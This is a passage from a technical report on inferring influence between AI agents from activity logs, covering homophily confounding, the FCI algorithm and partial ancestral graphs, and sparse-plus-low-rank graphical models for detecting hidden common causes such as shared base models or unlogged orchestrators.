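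That comparison accounts for backstories but not for shared models. Hashemi and Macy also found that agents' posts drifted away from their backstories over time. If they drifted towards whatever their model tends to write, two agents using the same model would converge without reading each other. The pairs also differ in age. The data cover about thirteen months, so only pairs that formed near the start could have been connected for a year. A more convincing test would compare connected pairs with equally similar pairs of the same age that never connected.

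In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) used a stricter design on the same platform. They had a language model score each agent's weekly posts from masculine-coded to feminine-coded, then tested whether an agent's score moved towards the previous week's average among the agents it followed. Their regression included *fixed effects*, which are separate terms for each agent and each week. The agent terms account for lasting differences between agents, including those caused by a base model that never changes, and the week terms account for anything that affects all agents equally. Estimated influence was near zero or statistically insignificant early on and clearly positive only in weeks 33 to 48.

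Fixed effects can't account for a change that affects only some agents. Chirper.ai ran its agents on a pool of models and switched between model variants around July 2023. If a switch changed the style of one group, and members of that group mostly followed each other, the change could look like influence in the regression. The July switch is a poor explanation for the positive result because it came months before week 33, but a later change to part of the pool would be a good one. Fadaei and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over such changes. Their finding is better evidence of influence than the sixfold rise, but it still depends on the assumption that no unrecorded change affected groups of connected agents that winter.

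Models may also affect links through visible labels. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that systems with several models commonly include each agent's model family in their metadata, and studies that label as a cue to group membership. Agents that can see these labels could sort themselves by model without relying on similarities in writing.

The same problem arises within single threads on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and concluded that conflict is contagious, because early hostile posts were followed by more conflict in later replies, but a divisive topic could have provoked both. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) recommends agent fixed effects for future work on the platform, but these would not remove the effect of a thread's topic, since an agent posts in many threads.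 The paper also suggests controlled simulations that vary prompts and model families, which would be more informative.

Price and colleagues found 14 closely connected Moltbook accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano in the same few sub-forums. The accounts may have persuaded one another, shared an operator or had the same interest, and the record of where they posted is compatible with all three explanations.

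### Separating similarity from influence

The most direct remedy is to record the hidden traits. Shalizi and Thomas show that it is enough to measure either the traits that affect links or the traits that affect behaviour. Measuring those that affect links may be realistic for agents. If a platform's feed determines which agents meet and the platform logs its ranking rule and inputs, an analyst can adjust for these without knowing every agent's model and prompt.

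In *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, Shalizi and McFowland (2016) estimate the traits from the links. In the simplest version, individuals belong to a fixed number of hidden communities, and the chance of a link between two individuals depends only on their communities. An algorithm groups the n individuals by their links, and the analyst adds the groups to a regression of behaviour on neighbours' past behaviour. As the network grows, the probability of even one wrong assignment shrinks to zero at least as fast as n·e^(−kn), for some positive constant k, so the estimate of influence approaches the true value.

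The theorem requires a complete network that stays fixed during the observations, communities of comparable size, and additive effects. Any trait that affects behaviour but not links must be unrelated to the communities. Agents that share a base model might form communities large enough to recover. Four accounts run by one operator among 22,000 would not, but that operator could still create a false link between them. One model in *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) addresses missing links by letting influence depend on estimated closeness between agents instead of on individual recorded links.

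Another test ignores the links, as the 40% comparison above does. Shalizi and Thomas suggest dividing the population into random halves many times and testing whether one half's past helps predict the other half's present. In their set-up, it does so only if there is contagion somewhere. The test has little power and does not identify who influenced whom. It also assumes that shared surroundings have no effect, so a single platform outage would produce a positive result.

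A comparison agent may be more practical. Shalizi and Thomas describe work by Elwert and Christakis that compares a person's real contact with a third person who is just as similar to them but could not have influenced them. An auditor could look for an agent that uses the same model as A and does the same kind of work, but whose output never reached B by any route. If B's activity tracks A's more closely than it tracks the comparison agent's, the difference is evidence of influence.

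If none of this is possible, the auditor can calculate how strong hidden similarity would have to be to explain the result. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, applies the rs/(r + s − 1) limit to linked pairs and tests it on votes in the US House of Representatives, which rejected a bank rescue on 29 September 2008 and passed an amended one four days later. After adjustment for party, 27.3% of members who first voted no switched when a colleague they had worked with had voted yes, compared with 23.7% when the colleague had voted no. The ratio is 1.155, with a lower 95% limit of 1.039.

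Clark then supposed that a hidden trait remained after the adjustment and compared its strength with that of party. The lower limit was 1.018, still above 1, when the trait was a quarter as strong as party, and 0.971 when it was half as strong. The result therefore does not hold if ideology or pressure from voters mattered half as much as party. For AI agents, a hidden trait's strength could be compared with that of the base model wherever the log records it.

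The adjustment reduces false positives but makes real contagion harder to detect. In Clark's simulations with a strong hidden trait and no contagion, the unadjusted test wrongly found contagion 31.7% of the time. The adjusted test never did, but it detected real contagion only 2% of the time. The method assumes that hidden traits stay constant, so it doesn't correct for a model update halfway through the log.

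### Unlogged intermediaries

A hidden agent can also stand between two logged ones. Suppose A sends work to an unlogged agent H, which passes it to B:

H = 0.8A + noise

B = 0.8H + noise

With all variances equal to 1, the correlation of A and B is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The log is again identical to one in which A influences B directly with b = 0.64.

This ambiguity is less serious than the one about common causes. Throttling A would reduce B's activity by the same amount in both systems, so the auditor is right to draw an arrow from A to B. But the arrow is direct only relative to the logged agents, so it doesn't establish that A contacts B. If the work travels through H, blocking messages from A to B would change nothing.

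A hidden intermediary is more misleading if it passes work to two logged agents. If H also drives C with strength 0.8, B and C correlate at 0.64, and still at 0.39 after adjustment for A, because H's own variation reaches both. H is an intermediary between A and B but a hidden common cause of B and C, so an analyst could easily mistake the correlation between B and C for influence between them.

### Assumptions that break the tie

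Resolving these ambiguities requires information that the log of two agents does not contain. This information can come from other agents' records, knowledge of the system or experiments. Ogburn warns against relying only on a model's mathematical form to protect against hidden causes, because the form then has to be correct, not just a useful approximation.

| Assumption | What it buys |
|---|---|
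| No hidden common cause, and B does not influence A | The total effect of A on B |
| A limit on the strength of all hidden causes together | A range for the effect, and its sign if the limit is tight enough |
| The log contains every trait that affects links, or every trait that affects behaviour | Influence between linked agents, free of hidden similarity |
| Hidden communities generate a complete, fixed network | Estimated substitutes for the hidden traits |
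| An *instrument*: something that changes A and can reach B only through A | The effect of A on B despite hidden causes, usually in a linear model |
| Several separate populations, each with its own surroundings | Removal of surroundings that stay constant within each population |
| Faithfulness, with enough unrelated agents in the log | Some arrows, and some signs of hidden causes |
| Few widespread hidden causes and few direct links | A separation of the two |
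| Random assignment of changes to A | Whether A influences B, whatever the hidden causes |

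## What conditional-independence search can recover

If two agents' activity in the log is unrelated, or becomes unrelated when a third agent's activity is held fixed, an analyst who assumes faithfulness can rule out every influence graph that would make them dependent. Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm that Peter Spirtes and colleagues introduced in 1995, applies this reasoning to all pairs of agents in a log. It allows for any number of hidden common causes of any strength.

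FCI needs a table with one column per logged agent, a statistical test of conditional independence and a significance level. It returns a *partial ancestral graph* (PAG), which shows the features shared by all graphs that fit the independences. In its basic form, it assumes that the rows are independent, that no agents influence each other in a loop, and that the rows were not selected based on what the agents did.

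### The steps of the search

1. Join every pair of agents by an edge with a circle at each end, written A o–o B. A circle means that the mark at that end is still unknown.
2. Test each joined pair for independence, first with nothing held fixed, then with one other agent held fixed, then two, and so on. The candidates are the agents still joined to either member of the pair. If a test finds independence, remove the edge and save the agents held fixed as the pair's *separating set*.
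3. Find every triple A – B – C in which A and C are not joined. If B is missing from the separating set of A and C, put arrowheads at B on both edges.
4. Retest the remaining pairs with larger sets of candidates, and remove more edges where a test finds independence.
5. Erase the arrowheads, repeat step 3 on the smaller graph, and apply a list of orientation rules until nothing changes.

Step 3 works because if B is not a collider between A and C, it must be in their separating set. Otherwise, the path through B would connect A and C unless the analyst held B fixed.

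Colombo and Maathuis (2014) point out that the first round of edge removal comes from an older algorithm, PC, which assumes that there are no hidden causes. Step 4 is included because hidden causes can make it necessary to hold fixed an agent that is joined to neither member of the pair. To find candidates, FCI follows paths outwards from each agent, and continues past another agent only if that agent is a collider on the path or its two neighbours on the path are joined to each other.

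The most useful orientation rule applies to a triple A – B – C in which A and C are not joined and an arrowhead already points from A into B. If step 3 did not make B a collider, the other edge must be B → C. Another rule prevents loops. If A → B → C and A is also joined to C, the edge between A and C gets an arrowhead at C. *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery* (Zhang, 2008) proved that FCI with the full set of rules finds everything about the causal structure that the independences determine. Resolving anything it leaves open would take other information, such as an experiment.

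For Gaussian data the usual test takes the correlation r that remains after adjusting for k other agents over n hours, and computes

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − k − 3)

At the 1% level, the analyst treats the two agents as independent if z lies between −2.58 and 2.58. With nothing held fixed, any correlation weaker than about 0.15 falls in that range for a 300-hour log, as does any weaker than about 0.36 for a 50-hour log. A short log therefore produces a sparse graph, which an auditor could easily mistake for evidence that the agents don't influence one another.

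### What the marks mean

The PAG summarises a set of simpler graphs called *maximal ancestral graphs* (MAGs). *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs* (Zhang, 2008) explains how to derive a MAG from a complete influence graph that includes the hidden causes. The MAG contains only the logged agents, and an edge joins two of them if no set of other logged agents separates them. The edge is A → B if A influences B, directly or indirectly, and A ↔ B, a bidirected edge, if neither influences the other. The graph is *ancestral* because it has no loops of arrows and no bidirected edge between two agents when a chain of arrows leads from one to the other. It is *maximal* because every pair without an edge has a separating set.

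Several MAGs can imply the same independences. The PAG has the same edges as all of them, and each end of an edge has a tail or arrowhead if the MAGs all agree on that mark, or a circle if they differ. On an edge between A and B, a tail at A means that A influences B, and an arrowhead at A means that it does not. The marks at the two ends together give the following readings.

| Edge in the PAG | What it means if the assumptions hold |
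|---|---|
| A → B | A influences B, perhaps through other agents; a hidden cause may also affect both |
| A ↔ B | Neither influences the other, and they share a hidden common cause |
| A o→ B | B does not influence A; A influences B, or a hidden cause affects both, or both are true |
| A o–o B | No logged agents separate A and B; everything else is open |
| No edge | Neither influences the other directly, and no hidden cause acts directly on both |

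An arrow in a PAG is therefore not the same as a direct edge in an influence graph.

### Three small systems

Suppose two research agents, A and B, send their findings to a writer, C, which sends drafts to an editor, D. The influence graph is A → C ← B with C → D. FCI finds that A and B are independent, and that each is independent of D given C, so it removes three of the six possible edges. C is not in the separating set of A and B, so the edges from both get arrowheads at C. C is in the separating set of A and D, so it is not a collider between them, and the orientation rule gives C → D. The other two edges remain A o→ C and B o→ C, because a hidden common cause could explain either one.

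The arrow from C to D also rules out a hidden common cause of the two. If an unlogged agent L drove both, C would be a collider on the path A → C ← L → D, and holding C fixed would make A and D dependent. Zhang calls an arrow with this guarantee *visible*. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) adds a criterion for direct influence. C → D meets it because the PAG contains no other possible route from C to D. Here too, "direct" refers only to the logged agents, so an unlogged formatting agent between C and D would not change the PAG.

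This guarantee depends on a test that finds no dependence, and a test can miss real dependence when there is little data. Let C = A + B + L + noise and D = C + L + noise, where A, B, L and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The correlation of A and D given C is then −0.22, but would be 0 without L. A test at the 1% level would detect this correlation in about 89% of 300-hour logs but only 14% of 50-hour logs. FCI could therefore wrongly rule out the hidden cause L in most 50-hour logs.

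The second system is the support desk, A → B ← H → C ← D, where H is the supplier's unlogged orchestrator. A is independent of C and D, and B is independent of D, so only the edges A – B, B – C and C – D remain. B is not in the separating set of A and C, so it gets arrowheads from both. C gets arrowheads from B and D for the same reason. The result is

A o→ B ↔ C ←o D

B and C are dependent although neither influences the other, so there must be a hidden common cause. No graph of plain arrows between the four logged agents would imply exactly these independences. Ali, Richardson and Spirtes give a medical example of the same pattern, where a hidden variable produces a bidirected edge between Pcp, a type of pneumonia, and CD4, a count of immune cells. A bidirected edge between B and C means that throttling B will not reduce C's activity, but the operator cannot tell from it whether the hidden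 cause is an orchestrator, a person or something else.

A and D make this possible. If the log held only B and C, FCI would return B o–o C. An auditor who suspects a hidden cause behind two agents should therefore add to the log agents that influence one of them and are independent of the other.

In the third system, A writes task lists, M turns them into tickets and B works through the tickets, while an unlogged manager H instructs both M and B. The influence graph is A → M → B, with H → M and H → B. A never contacts B, but the two remain dependent when the analyst holds M fixed, because M is a collider on the path A → M ← H → B and holding it fixed opens that path. Let M = A + H + noise and B = M + H + noise, where A, H and the noise terms again have variances of 1. The correlation of A and B is 0.38 with nothing held fixed and −0.32 given M, so holding logged agents fixed cannot make A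 and B independent.

A path like this is called an *inducing path*, meaning that every logged agent between its two ends is a collider on the path and influences at least one of the ends. FCI leaves A and B joined, and with only these three agents in the log, it returns a triangle in which each edge has a circle at both ends.

More agents would help establish the direction of influence, but not whether it is direct. If two unrelated agents fed into A, FCI would return A → B as a visible arrow, correctly indicating that A influences B and that no hidden cause drives both. But an operator who tried to block messages from A to B would block nothing, because A sends none directly to B. Mooij and Claassen's criterion avoids the mistake of treating the arrow as direct, because A → M o–o B remains as another possible route.

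### A hidden cause that reaches every agent

These examples depend on finding independent pairs of agents. Suppose instead that all the logged agents share one base model, and that the provider's updates or similar inputs make their activity rise and fall together. The path between any two agents through the base model then stays open whichever other agents the auditor conditions on, so a correct test cannot remove any edge, however the agents influence one another. With ten agents, FCI would return all 45 edges with circles at both ends, and the auditor would learn nothing about who influences whom.

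In the research team, for example, A and B would no longer be independent, so FCI could not identify C as a collider or orient C → D.

A real log would give a different and possibly worse result. Suppose each agent's activity is H plus noise, each with variance 1. The correlation between two agents falls from 1/2 to 1/(k + 2) when k others are held fixed, because those others together give a good estimate of H. With five held fixed it is 0.14, just under 0.15, the smallest correlation that a test on 300 hours of data can detect. For any two of the ten agents, there are 56 sets of five others to hold fixed, and FCI removes the edge between the two as soon as one test finds no dependence. The graph would therefore be missing some edges only because there was too little data, and FCI would derive arrowheads from their absence.

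The remedy is to record the cause, so that the analyst can hold it fixed in every test. For example, the table could have columns for the model version and total workload. A log that covers agents on several models may also contain some independent pairs, though probably not many if the agents do similar work.

### Accuracy on simulated data

Statisticians measure FCI's accuracy by simulating data from known graphs and hiding some of the variables. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, compared FCI with several newer methods, including these three:

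- BOSS-FCI first finds the graph of plain arrows that best fits the data, with a penalty for each extra edge, and then removes edges with FCI's tests.
- FCIT starts from the same kind of graph but tests only sets that would block the open paths between two variables.
- LV-Dumb converts the best-fitting graph directly into a PAG and does no further tests. It never draws a bidirected edge.

The main simulations had 20 measured variables and 0, 4 or 8 hidden ones, with between 200 and 5,000 rows of data and 20 runs for each combination. All relations were linear with Gaussian noise, exactly as the tests assume. For graphs with an average of four edges per variable, nearly all the edges that the methods drew were real. The methods did worse on arrowheads. FCI's arrowheads were the least accurate, and even the best methods, FCIT and LV-Dumb, found only about 60% of the true arrowheads in the largest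 samples.

A larger simulation had 100 measured variables, 10 hidden ones and 1,000 rows. Ramsey and colleagues checked the marks against the true graph:

| Method | Correct arrowheads | Correct → | Correct ↔ | Valid PAGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCI | 65% | 82% | 4% | 5% |
| BOSS-FCI | 90% | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| FCIT | 99% | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| LV-Dumb | 99% | 93% | none drawn | 100% |

The ↔ column matters most to anyone looking for hidden causes, because in theory a bidirected edge proves a hidden common cause. At this size, at least nine in ten of these edges were wrong, though the scoring is a little strict because it counts only hidden variables that act directly on both ends. Ramsey and colleagues suggest treating bidirected edges with caution in large models. An auditor could use one as a reason to look for an unlogged agent, but not as evidence that there is one.

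The last column concerns whether the output is a valid PAG. A graph is invalid if its marks contradict each other, for example if it contains both A ↔ B and a chain of arrows from A to B. This happens when some of the tests gave wrong answers, so an analyst can tell from the output alone that something went wrong. FCIT reverses any step that would produce an invalid graph. LV-Dumb's graphs are always valid but can still be inaccurate.

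It may seem odd that LV-Dumb does so well when it can't represent the thing that FCI exists to find. The support desk shows why. Its best-fitting graph of plain arrows could be A → B → C ← D with an extra arrow A → C, which LV-Dumb would convert to

A o–o B o→ C ←o D, plus A o→ C

Three of these four edges are real, and both arrowheads on the real edges are correct. LV-Dumb misses the arrowheads at B that would have revealed the hidden cause, but this lowers only its recall. In a graph with 100 variables and ten hidden causes, most arrowheads are unrelated to hidden causes, so missing the ones that are related lowers the score only slightly. The 20-variable scores also average over runs with no hidden variables, which favours LV-Dumb. LV-Dumb is a sensible choice for a rough map of influence, but it is useless for finding unlogged agents.

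FCI's accuracy also varies greatly between simulations. Ruiz de Vargas, Padh and Kilbertus (2025), in *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery*, divided 15 to 36 variables into groups and generated 300 to 3,000 rows. In one simulation hidden causes could affect variables in different groups, and in the other only variables in the same group. FCI, which knew nothing about the groups, scored as follows:

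| | Hidden causes across groups | Hidden causes only within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn edges that were real | 29.2% | 92.1% |
| Real edges found | 17.6% | 71.0% |
| Drawn arrowheads that were correct | 20.4% | 70.5% |
| True arrowheads found | 10.1% | 46.4% |

Hidden causes that cross groups are more like a shared base model or a platform-wide instruction, so the first column is more worrying for agents. The graphs in the two simulations were also built differently, which may explain part of the gap.

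Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues then gave a modified version, Cluster-FCI, the true relations between the groups. When hidden causes stayed within groups, the share of correct arrowheads rose from 70.5% to 81.3%, and the average number of tests fell from 1,686 to 959. When hidden causes crossed groups, the share of true arrowheads found rose only from 10.1% to 16.1%. Operators often know some of these relations, for example because a network rule prevents billing agents from contacting research agents. But what they know has to be true of every channel, and a shared package cache or key–value store would make it false.

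### Too many tests on one log

A wrong test result can affect several edges. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) describe the two possible errors in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. If a test wrongly finds dependence, an extra edge can remain. If it wrongly finds independence, FCI deletes a real edge and may then lack the separating sets it needs to orient other edges.

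Wrongly finding independence is the greater danger, because one such result removes an edge. Suppose A influences B, and each test has a 99% chance of detecting their dependence. If six other agents are joined to A, the search can hold fixed any of 64 subsets of them. If the tests were independent, the edge would survive all 64 with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. The tests use the same data, so the true figure is higher, but the edge is still much less likely to survive all 64 tests than any single one. Ramsey and colleagues call this the *repeated testing problem*, and designed FCIT to reduce it by running fewer tests.

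The order of the columns can also change the result, since removing one edge affects which sets FCI tries next. Colombo and Maathuis developed versions that avoid this. One, the majority rule, considers all the sets that separate A and C, and marks B as a collider only if most of them exclude B. If exactly half include B, the triple stays unoriented.

The test must also suit the data. Averin and colleagues distinguish six families of tests, including partial correlations for roughly linear data, contingency tables for categories, and kernel methods for more complicated relations. Yes-or-no failure records would need contingency tables, which require rapidly increasing amounts of data as more agents are held fixed. Ten such agents have 1,024 possible combinations of values, so a month of hourly records can't cover them all. Hourly records are also rarely independent of one another. Gerhardus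 and Runge (2020) found in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* that versions of FCI for time series miss many real links when each variable depends strongly on its own past.

### Effects that cancel

A failure of faithfulness can produce a wrong graph even when every test is correct. At the support desk with a shared budget, the budget exactly cancels the correlation that the orchestrator causes between B and C, so FCI would remove their edge. It would keep an edge between A and C, because A reduces C's activity through B, and this produces a correlation of −0.20. The rest of the search would then give

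B o→ A ↔ C ←o D

The arrowhead at A on its edge with B wrongly indicates that A does not influence B. The bidirected edge between A and C wrongly indicates that they share a hidden cause. The pair that does share a hidden cause has no edge. Because the graph is a valid PAG, the auditor could not tell from the output that it is wrong.

Ramsey and colleagues note that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths are drawn at random, but near-cancellation can be common. An influence that leaves a correlation of 0.05 needs about 2,650 hours of data, or nearly four months, for an even chance of detection at the 1% level. Some statisticians replace faithfulness with stronger assumptions that rule out very weak dependences in certain parts of the graph. These assumptions are hard to justify for a system in which engineers have installed quotas and load balancers.

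A more practical remedy is to compare periods when the operator set different budgets, because a cancellation that was exact under one budget will probably not be exact under another. This requires that the operator chose the budgets without regard to the agents' activity. Selecting the hours when some of the budget was left over would not work, because B and C both affect the amount left, which makes it a collider.

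### Agents that copy each other

Copying causes a different failure of faithfulness, and it is probably common among agents. Suppose B forwards A's output word for word and C acts on what B sends, so that A → B → C. Because A and B always match, once the analyst holds one fixed, the other gives no further information about C. As *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains, the PC algorithm then removes both edges to C. FCI begins with the same search, so it removes them too. C ends up with no edges, even if its correlation with both A and B is 0.7.

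B doesn't have to copy A exactly for this problem to arise. Suppose A's output has a variance of 1, B adds its own variation with a variance of 0.01, and C = B + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1. The correlation of B and C given A is then 0.10, which a test on a 300-hour log would usually miss. An agent that lightly rephrases what it receives could therefore have the same effect on the search as one that forwards it unchanged.

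Agents that summarise others by a fixed formula, such as one that reports the average score of five reviewers, cause a similar problem. *Factored space models* (2024) uses the example of an average, which the individual values determine completely, so it seems irrelevant to anything downstream once the analyst knows those values. The paper shows that when one variable determines another, generally no graph has d-separations that exactly match the independences.

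One remedy is to drop the determined column, as Ramsey and colleagues did when they removed the fire-danger indices from forest-fire data before running FCIT. Other methods add tests for pairs of variables that carry the same information about a third. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), the earlier methods of both kinds do not allow for hidden common causes.

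Merging near-copies into one node may be better for agent logs. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that nearly identical variables can violate faithfulness inside a group while the groups still satisfy it. If A and B become one node, the search can find that this node is connected to C, but not which of the two C responded to. The auditor would need message records or an experiment to find that out.

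### Feedback loops

Agents often revise each other's work. If a planner and a critic exchange drafts many times an hour, then in hourly data each influences the other within a single time step. FCI's original theory excluded such cycles.

Mooij and Claassen proved that the unmodified FCI algorithm's output is still correct when agents influence one another in loops, assuming a form of faithfulness that uses a different rule for blocking paths. Under this rule, conditioning on a non-collider blocks a path only if the path leads from it to an agent outside its own loop. The proof also assumes that the agents' mutual responses settle on a single outcome and that there is no selection in the log.

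The graph becomes less informative, though. Holding P fixed does not separate A from Q, because P and Q belong to the same loop, so A stays joined to Q even if A sends tasks only to P. P and Q are always joined by P o–o Q, since an arrowhead at either end would wrongly rule out one agent's influence on the other. An arrowhead between two agents therefore rules out a loop between them, while circles at both ends leave one possible.

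The modified rule suits quantities that settle after nonlinear interactions. With linear relations or yes-or-no variables, a loop can produce extra independences that violate the modified form of faithfulness, so the proof may not apply to a log of failures. An alternative is to use shorter time steps, which put P's first and second drafts in separate rows so that the influence runs forward in time.

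### Logs that keep only some events

Keeping only some events can make unrelated agents look linked, as with the logs kept only from alarm hours, and the false link can be strong. Suppose three agents' hourly activity follows B = A + C + noise, where A, C and the noise are independent with variance 1. If the log keeps only the busiest 10% of B's hours, the correlation between A and C changes from 0 to −0.38, and FCI would draw an edge between them.

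FCI has extra rules for this kind of selection. They add a plain line, A — C, which means that both agents influence whether an event enters the log. Allowing for selection weakens other conclusions, because a tail at A on an edge to B then means only that A influences B or influences which events are logged. Even with these rules, FCI would return A o–o C if the table held only A and C, so it would not identify the selection. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues assumed no selection in their simulations, so their accuracy figures do not cover logs of this kind.

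The problem is much easier to avoid when setting up the log. Keeping a random 10% of hours takes about as much storage as keeping the busiest 10%, and it leaves the correlation between A and C at zero. An operator who also needs every alarm for debugging can store the hours with alarms in a separate file and leave that file out of the analysis.

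## Separating direct links from a few widespread hidden influences

FCI fails when a hidden cause reaches every agent, because no pair of agents is then independent. *Latent Gaussian graphical models* work best in that case. They use the covariance matrix of the logged agents' activity to estimate an undirected graph of links between agents and the number of hidden influences behind the remaining correlation. They assume that each agent has few links to other agents and that each hidden influence reaches many agents.

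### The precision matrix of an incomplete log

The *precision matrix* K is the inverse of the covariance matrix. In Gaussian data, a zero in row i and column j means that agents i and j are independent given all the other variables. The correlation between the two agents after adjusting for those variables is −K_ij/√(K_ii K_jj), so a negative entry means that they tend to rise and fall together after this adjustment.

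Suppose for a moment that an analyst could see everything. Let x be the activity of the logged agents and h the values of the hidden variables, all measured as deviations from their averages. The full precision matrix then has a block K_OO for the logged agents, a block K_HH for the hidden variables, and a block K_OH (or K_HO, its transpose) for the ties between the two groups. The probability density is proportional to e^(−Q/2), where

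Q = xᵀK_OO x + 2xᵀK_OH h + hᵀK_HH h

The log doesn't contain h, so the density of x alone comes from integrating over every possible h. Completing the square turns the last two terms into

(h + K_HH⁻¹K_HO x)ᵀ K_HH (h + K_HH⁻¹K_HO x) − xᵀK_OH K_HH⁻¹K_HO x

The first part integrates to the same constant for every x, because x only moves the centre of the bell curve. The second part stays, and the precision matrix of the logged agents is therefore

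K_OO − K_OH K_HH⁻¹ K_HO

This is usually written as S − L, where S = K_OO holds the links that would remain if the hidden variables were known, and L is the effect of leaving those variables out. S is *sparse*, or mostly zeros, if there are few such links. The *rank* of L, the number of independent patterns needed to build it, is at most the number of hidden variables, because K_OH has one column for each.

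With one hidden variable, every entry of L is the product of two agents' ties to that variable, divided by K_HH. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs but have only a hundred such ties, so one hidden variable can produce only a very restricted pattern of entries. A direct link between two agents breaks this pattern, so it may be possible to distinguish direct links from the hidden variable's influence.

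### Five agents and one hidden cause

Suppose an unlogged scheduler affects each of five agents. Agents 1 and 2 have a true link of −0.3, and no other pair of agents has one. The scheduler's link to each agent is also −0.3, and every diagonal entry of the full matrix, including K_HH, is 1. Every entry of L is then (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09.

| | S | L | The log's precision matrix, S − L |
|---|---|---|---|
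| Agents 1 and 2 | −0.3 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| Each of the other nine pairs | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Each diagonal entry | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The *graphical lasso*, the standard method for complete logs, estimates a precision matrix with few nonzero entries. With enough data, it would find ten links here, although only one is real. The nine false links have adjusted correlations of about 0.10. A test at the 1% level would detect each of them in only about 19% of 300-hour logs, but in more than half of logs longer than about 680 hours, so collecting more data adds false links to the graph.

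Ignoring every entry smaller than 0.2 would give an auditor the right graph in this example, but it wouldn't work in general because a hidden cause can also conceal a link. If agents 1 and 2 competed for work and had a true entry of +0.09, the entry computed from the log would be exactly zero.

In large populations, the false entries are tiny but still cause problems. Suppose 100 agents had no links but correlated across hours at 0.68, as Begin and colleagues' same-model agents did across questions. If each agent's own variation has variance 1, each of the 4,950 off-diagonal entries would be only about −0.01, because the other 98 agents together reveal the hidden cause almost perfectly. But a model that set all these entries to zero would treat the agents as independent, which contradicts the 0.68 correlation. The graphical lasso penalizes entries by their absolute size, so thousands of tiny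 entries add up to a large penalty.

### Splitting the matrix

Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2012), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, estimate the two parts together. From the covariance matrix Σⁿ of n rows of the log, they choose S and L to minimise

−ℓ(S − L; Σⁿ) + λ(γ‖S‖₁ + tr(L))

where S − L must be a valid precision matrix and L can have no negative eigenvalues. The first term measures how badly the model fits the data, with ℓ(K; Σ) = log det K − tr(KΣ).

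The penalty ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, and it pushes weak links to exactly zero. The penalty tr(L) is the sum of the eigenvalues of L, and it pushes small eigenvalues to zero in the same way, which reduces the number of hidden influences. A larger λ makes both parts simpler, and γ sets how heavily links are penalized relative to hidden influences. The problem is *convex*, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

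The five-agent example shows what γ does. Suppose there is unlimited data and λ is close to zero, so that S − L must match the log's precision matrix and the penalties only decide how to split it. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the penalty on S ignores the diagonal, as in several later versions. Three splits matter:

- All ten links and no hidden influence cost 2.4γ.
- One link and one hidden influence, which is the truth, cost 0.6γ + 0.45.
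- No links and two hidden influences cost 1.05.

The true split has the lowest objective value of all possible splits when γ is between 0.25 and 1. Below 0.25 the method returns ten links, and above 1 it returns none. Chandrasekaran and colleagues advise solving the problem for several values of γ and choosing a range where the links and the rank stay the same. This is sensible, but in the example each of the three answers is stable over its own range, so stability alone would not identify the right one.

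The estimated rank counts hidden influences without saying what they are. Many different sets of hidden variables produce the same L, so an auditor who finds a rank of two can't tell whether it reflects two base models, or a base model and a scheduler. (Rank tests on smaller groups of agents can sometimes locate an individual hidden agent.)

### When a hidden agent looks like a link

We can replace the true link between agents 1 and 2 with a second unlogged agent tied only to those two, with ties of about −0.55. This agent adds 0.55² ≈ 0.3 to L for that pair and zero for every other pair. The off-diagonal entries of the log's precision matrix stay at −0.39 and −0.09. Only the diagonal entries for agents 1 and 2 change, and they don't help separate S from L, because S can have any diagonal.

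Every γ that gave the right answer in the original example now gives the wrong one, a link of −0.3 between agents 1 and 2. A γ above 1 would correctly yield two hidden influences here, but it would have missed the real link there.

This happens because the second agent's contribution is itself both sparse and low-rank. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Wainwright (2012) gives the example of a matrix δzzᵀ, where z has only a few nonzero entries. However small δ is, an analyst can either add this matrix to S, which stays sparse, or subtract it from L, whose rank stays low.

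Chandrasekaran and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the hidden influences reach many agents and that the links not be concentrated on a few. They measure how widely the hidden influences spread with a quantity ξ. It is the largest single entry in any change to L that preserves L's rank to first order, with each change scaled so that multiplying a vector by it never makes the vector longer. If a hidden cause affects m agents equally and no others, ξ = 2√(m − 1)/m.

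| Hidden cause | Agents affected | ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Private go-between | 2 | 1.00 |
| Operator of four accounts | 4 | 0.87 |
| Base model behind half of 100 agents | 50 | 0.28 |
| Base model behind all 100 agents | 100 | 0.20 |

A base model that drives every agent is therefore the favourable case, provided its effect varies over the log, while a private go-between is the worst case. If the go-between relays work from one agent to the other, the false direct link between them at least reflects a real influence of one on the other, which it does not if the go-between instructs both. The four busy Moltbook accounts that probably shared a controller would appear as a cluster of up to six links.

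The condition on links uses a second quantity, μ, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector if the matrix has zeros wherever S does and no entry larger than 1 in absolute value. μ can't exceed the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of S, counting the diagonal. A logged orchestrator with links to every other agent makes μ large, and the method may then mistake the orchestrator's influence for a hidden one. The best-connected agent on Moltbook might cause this problem even in a complete log.

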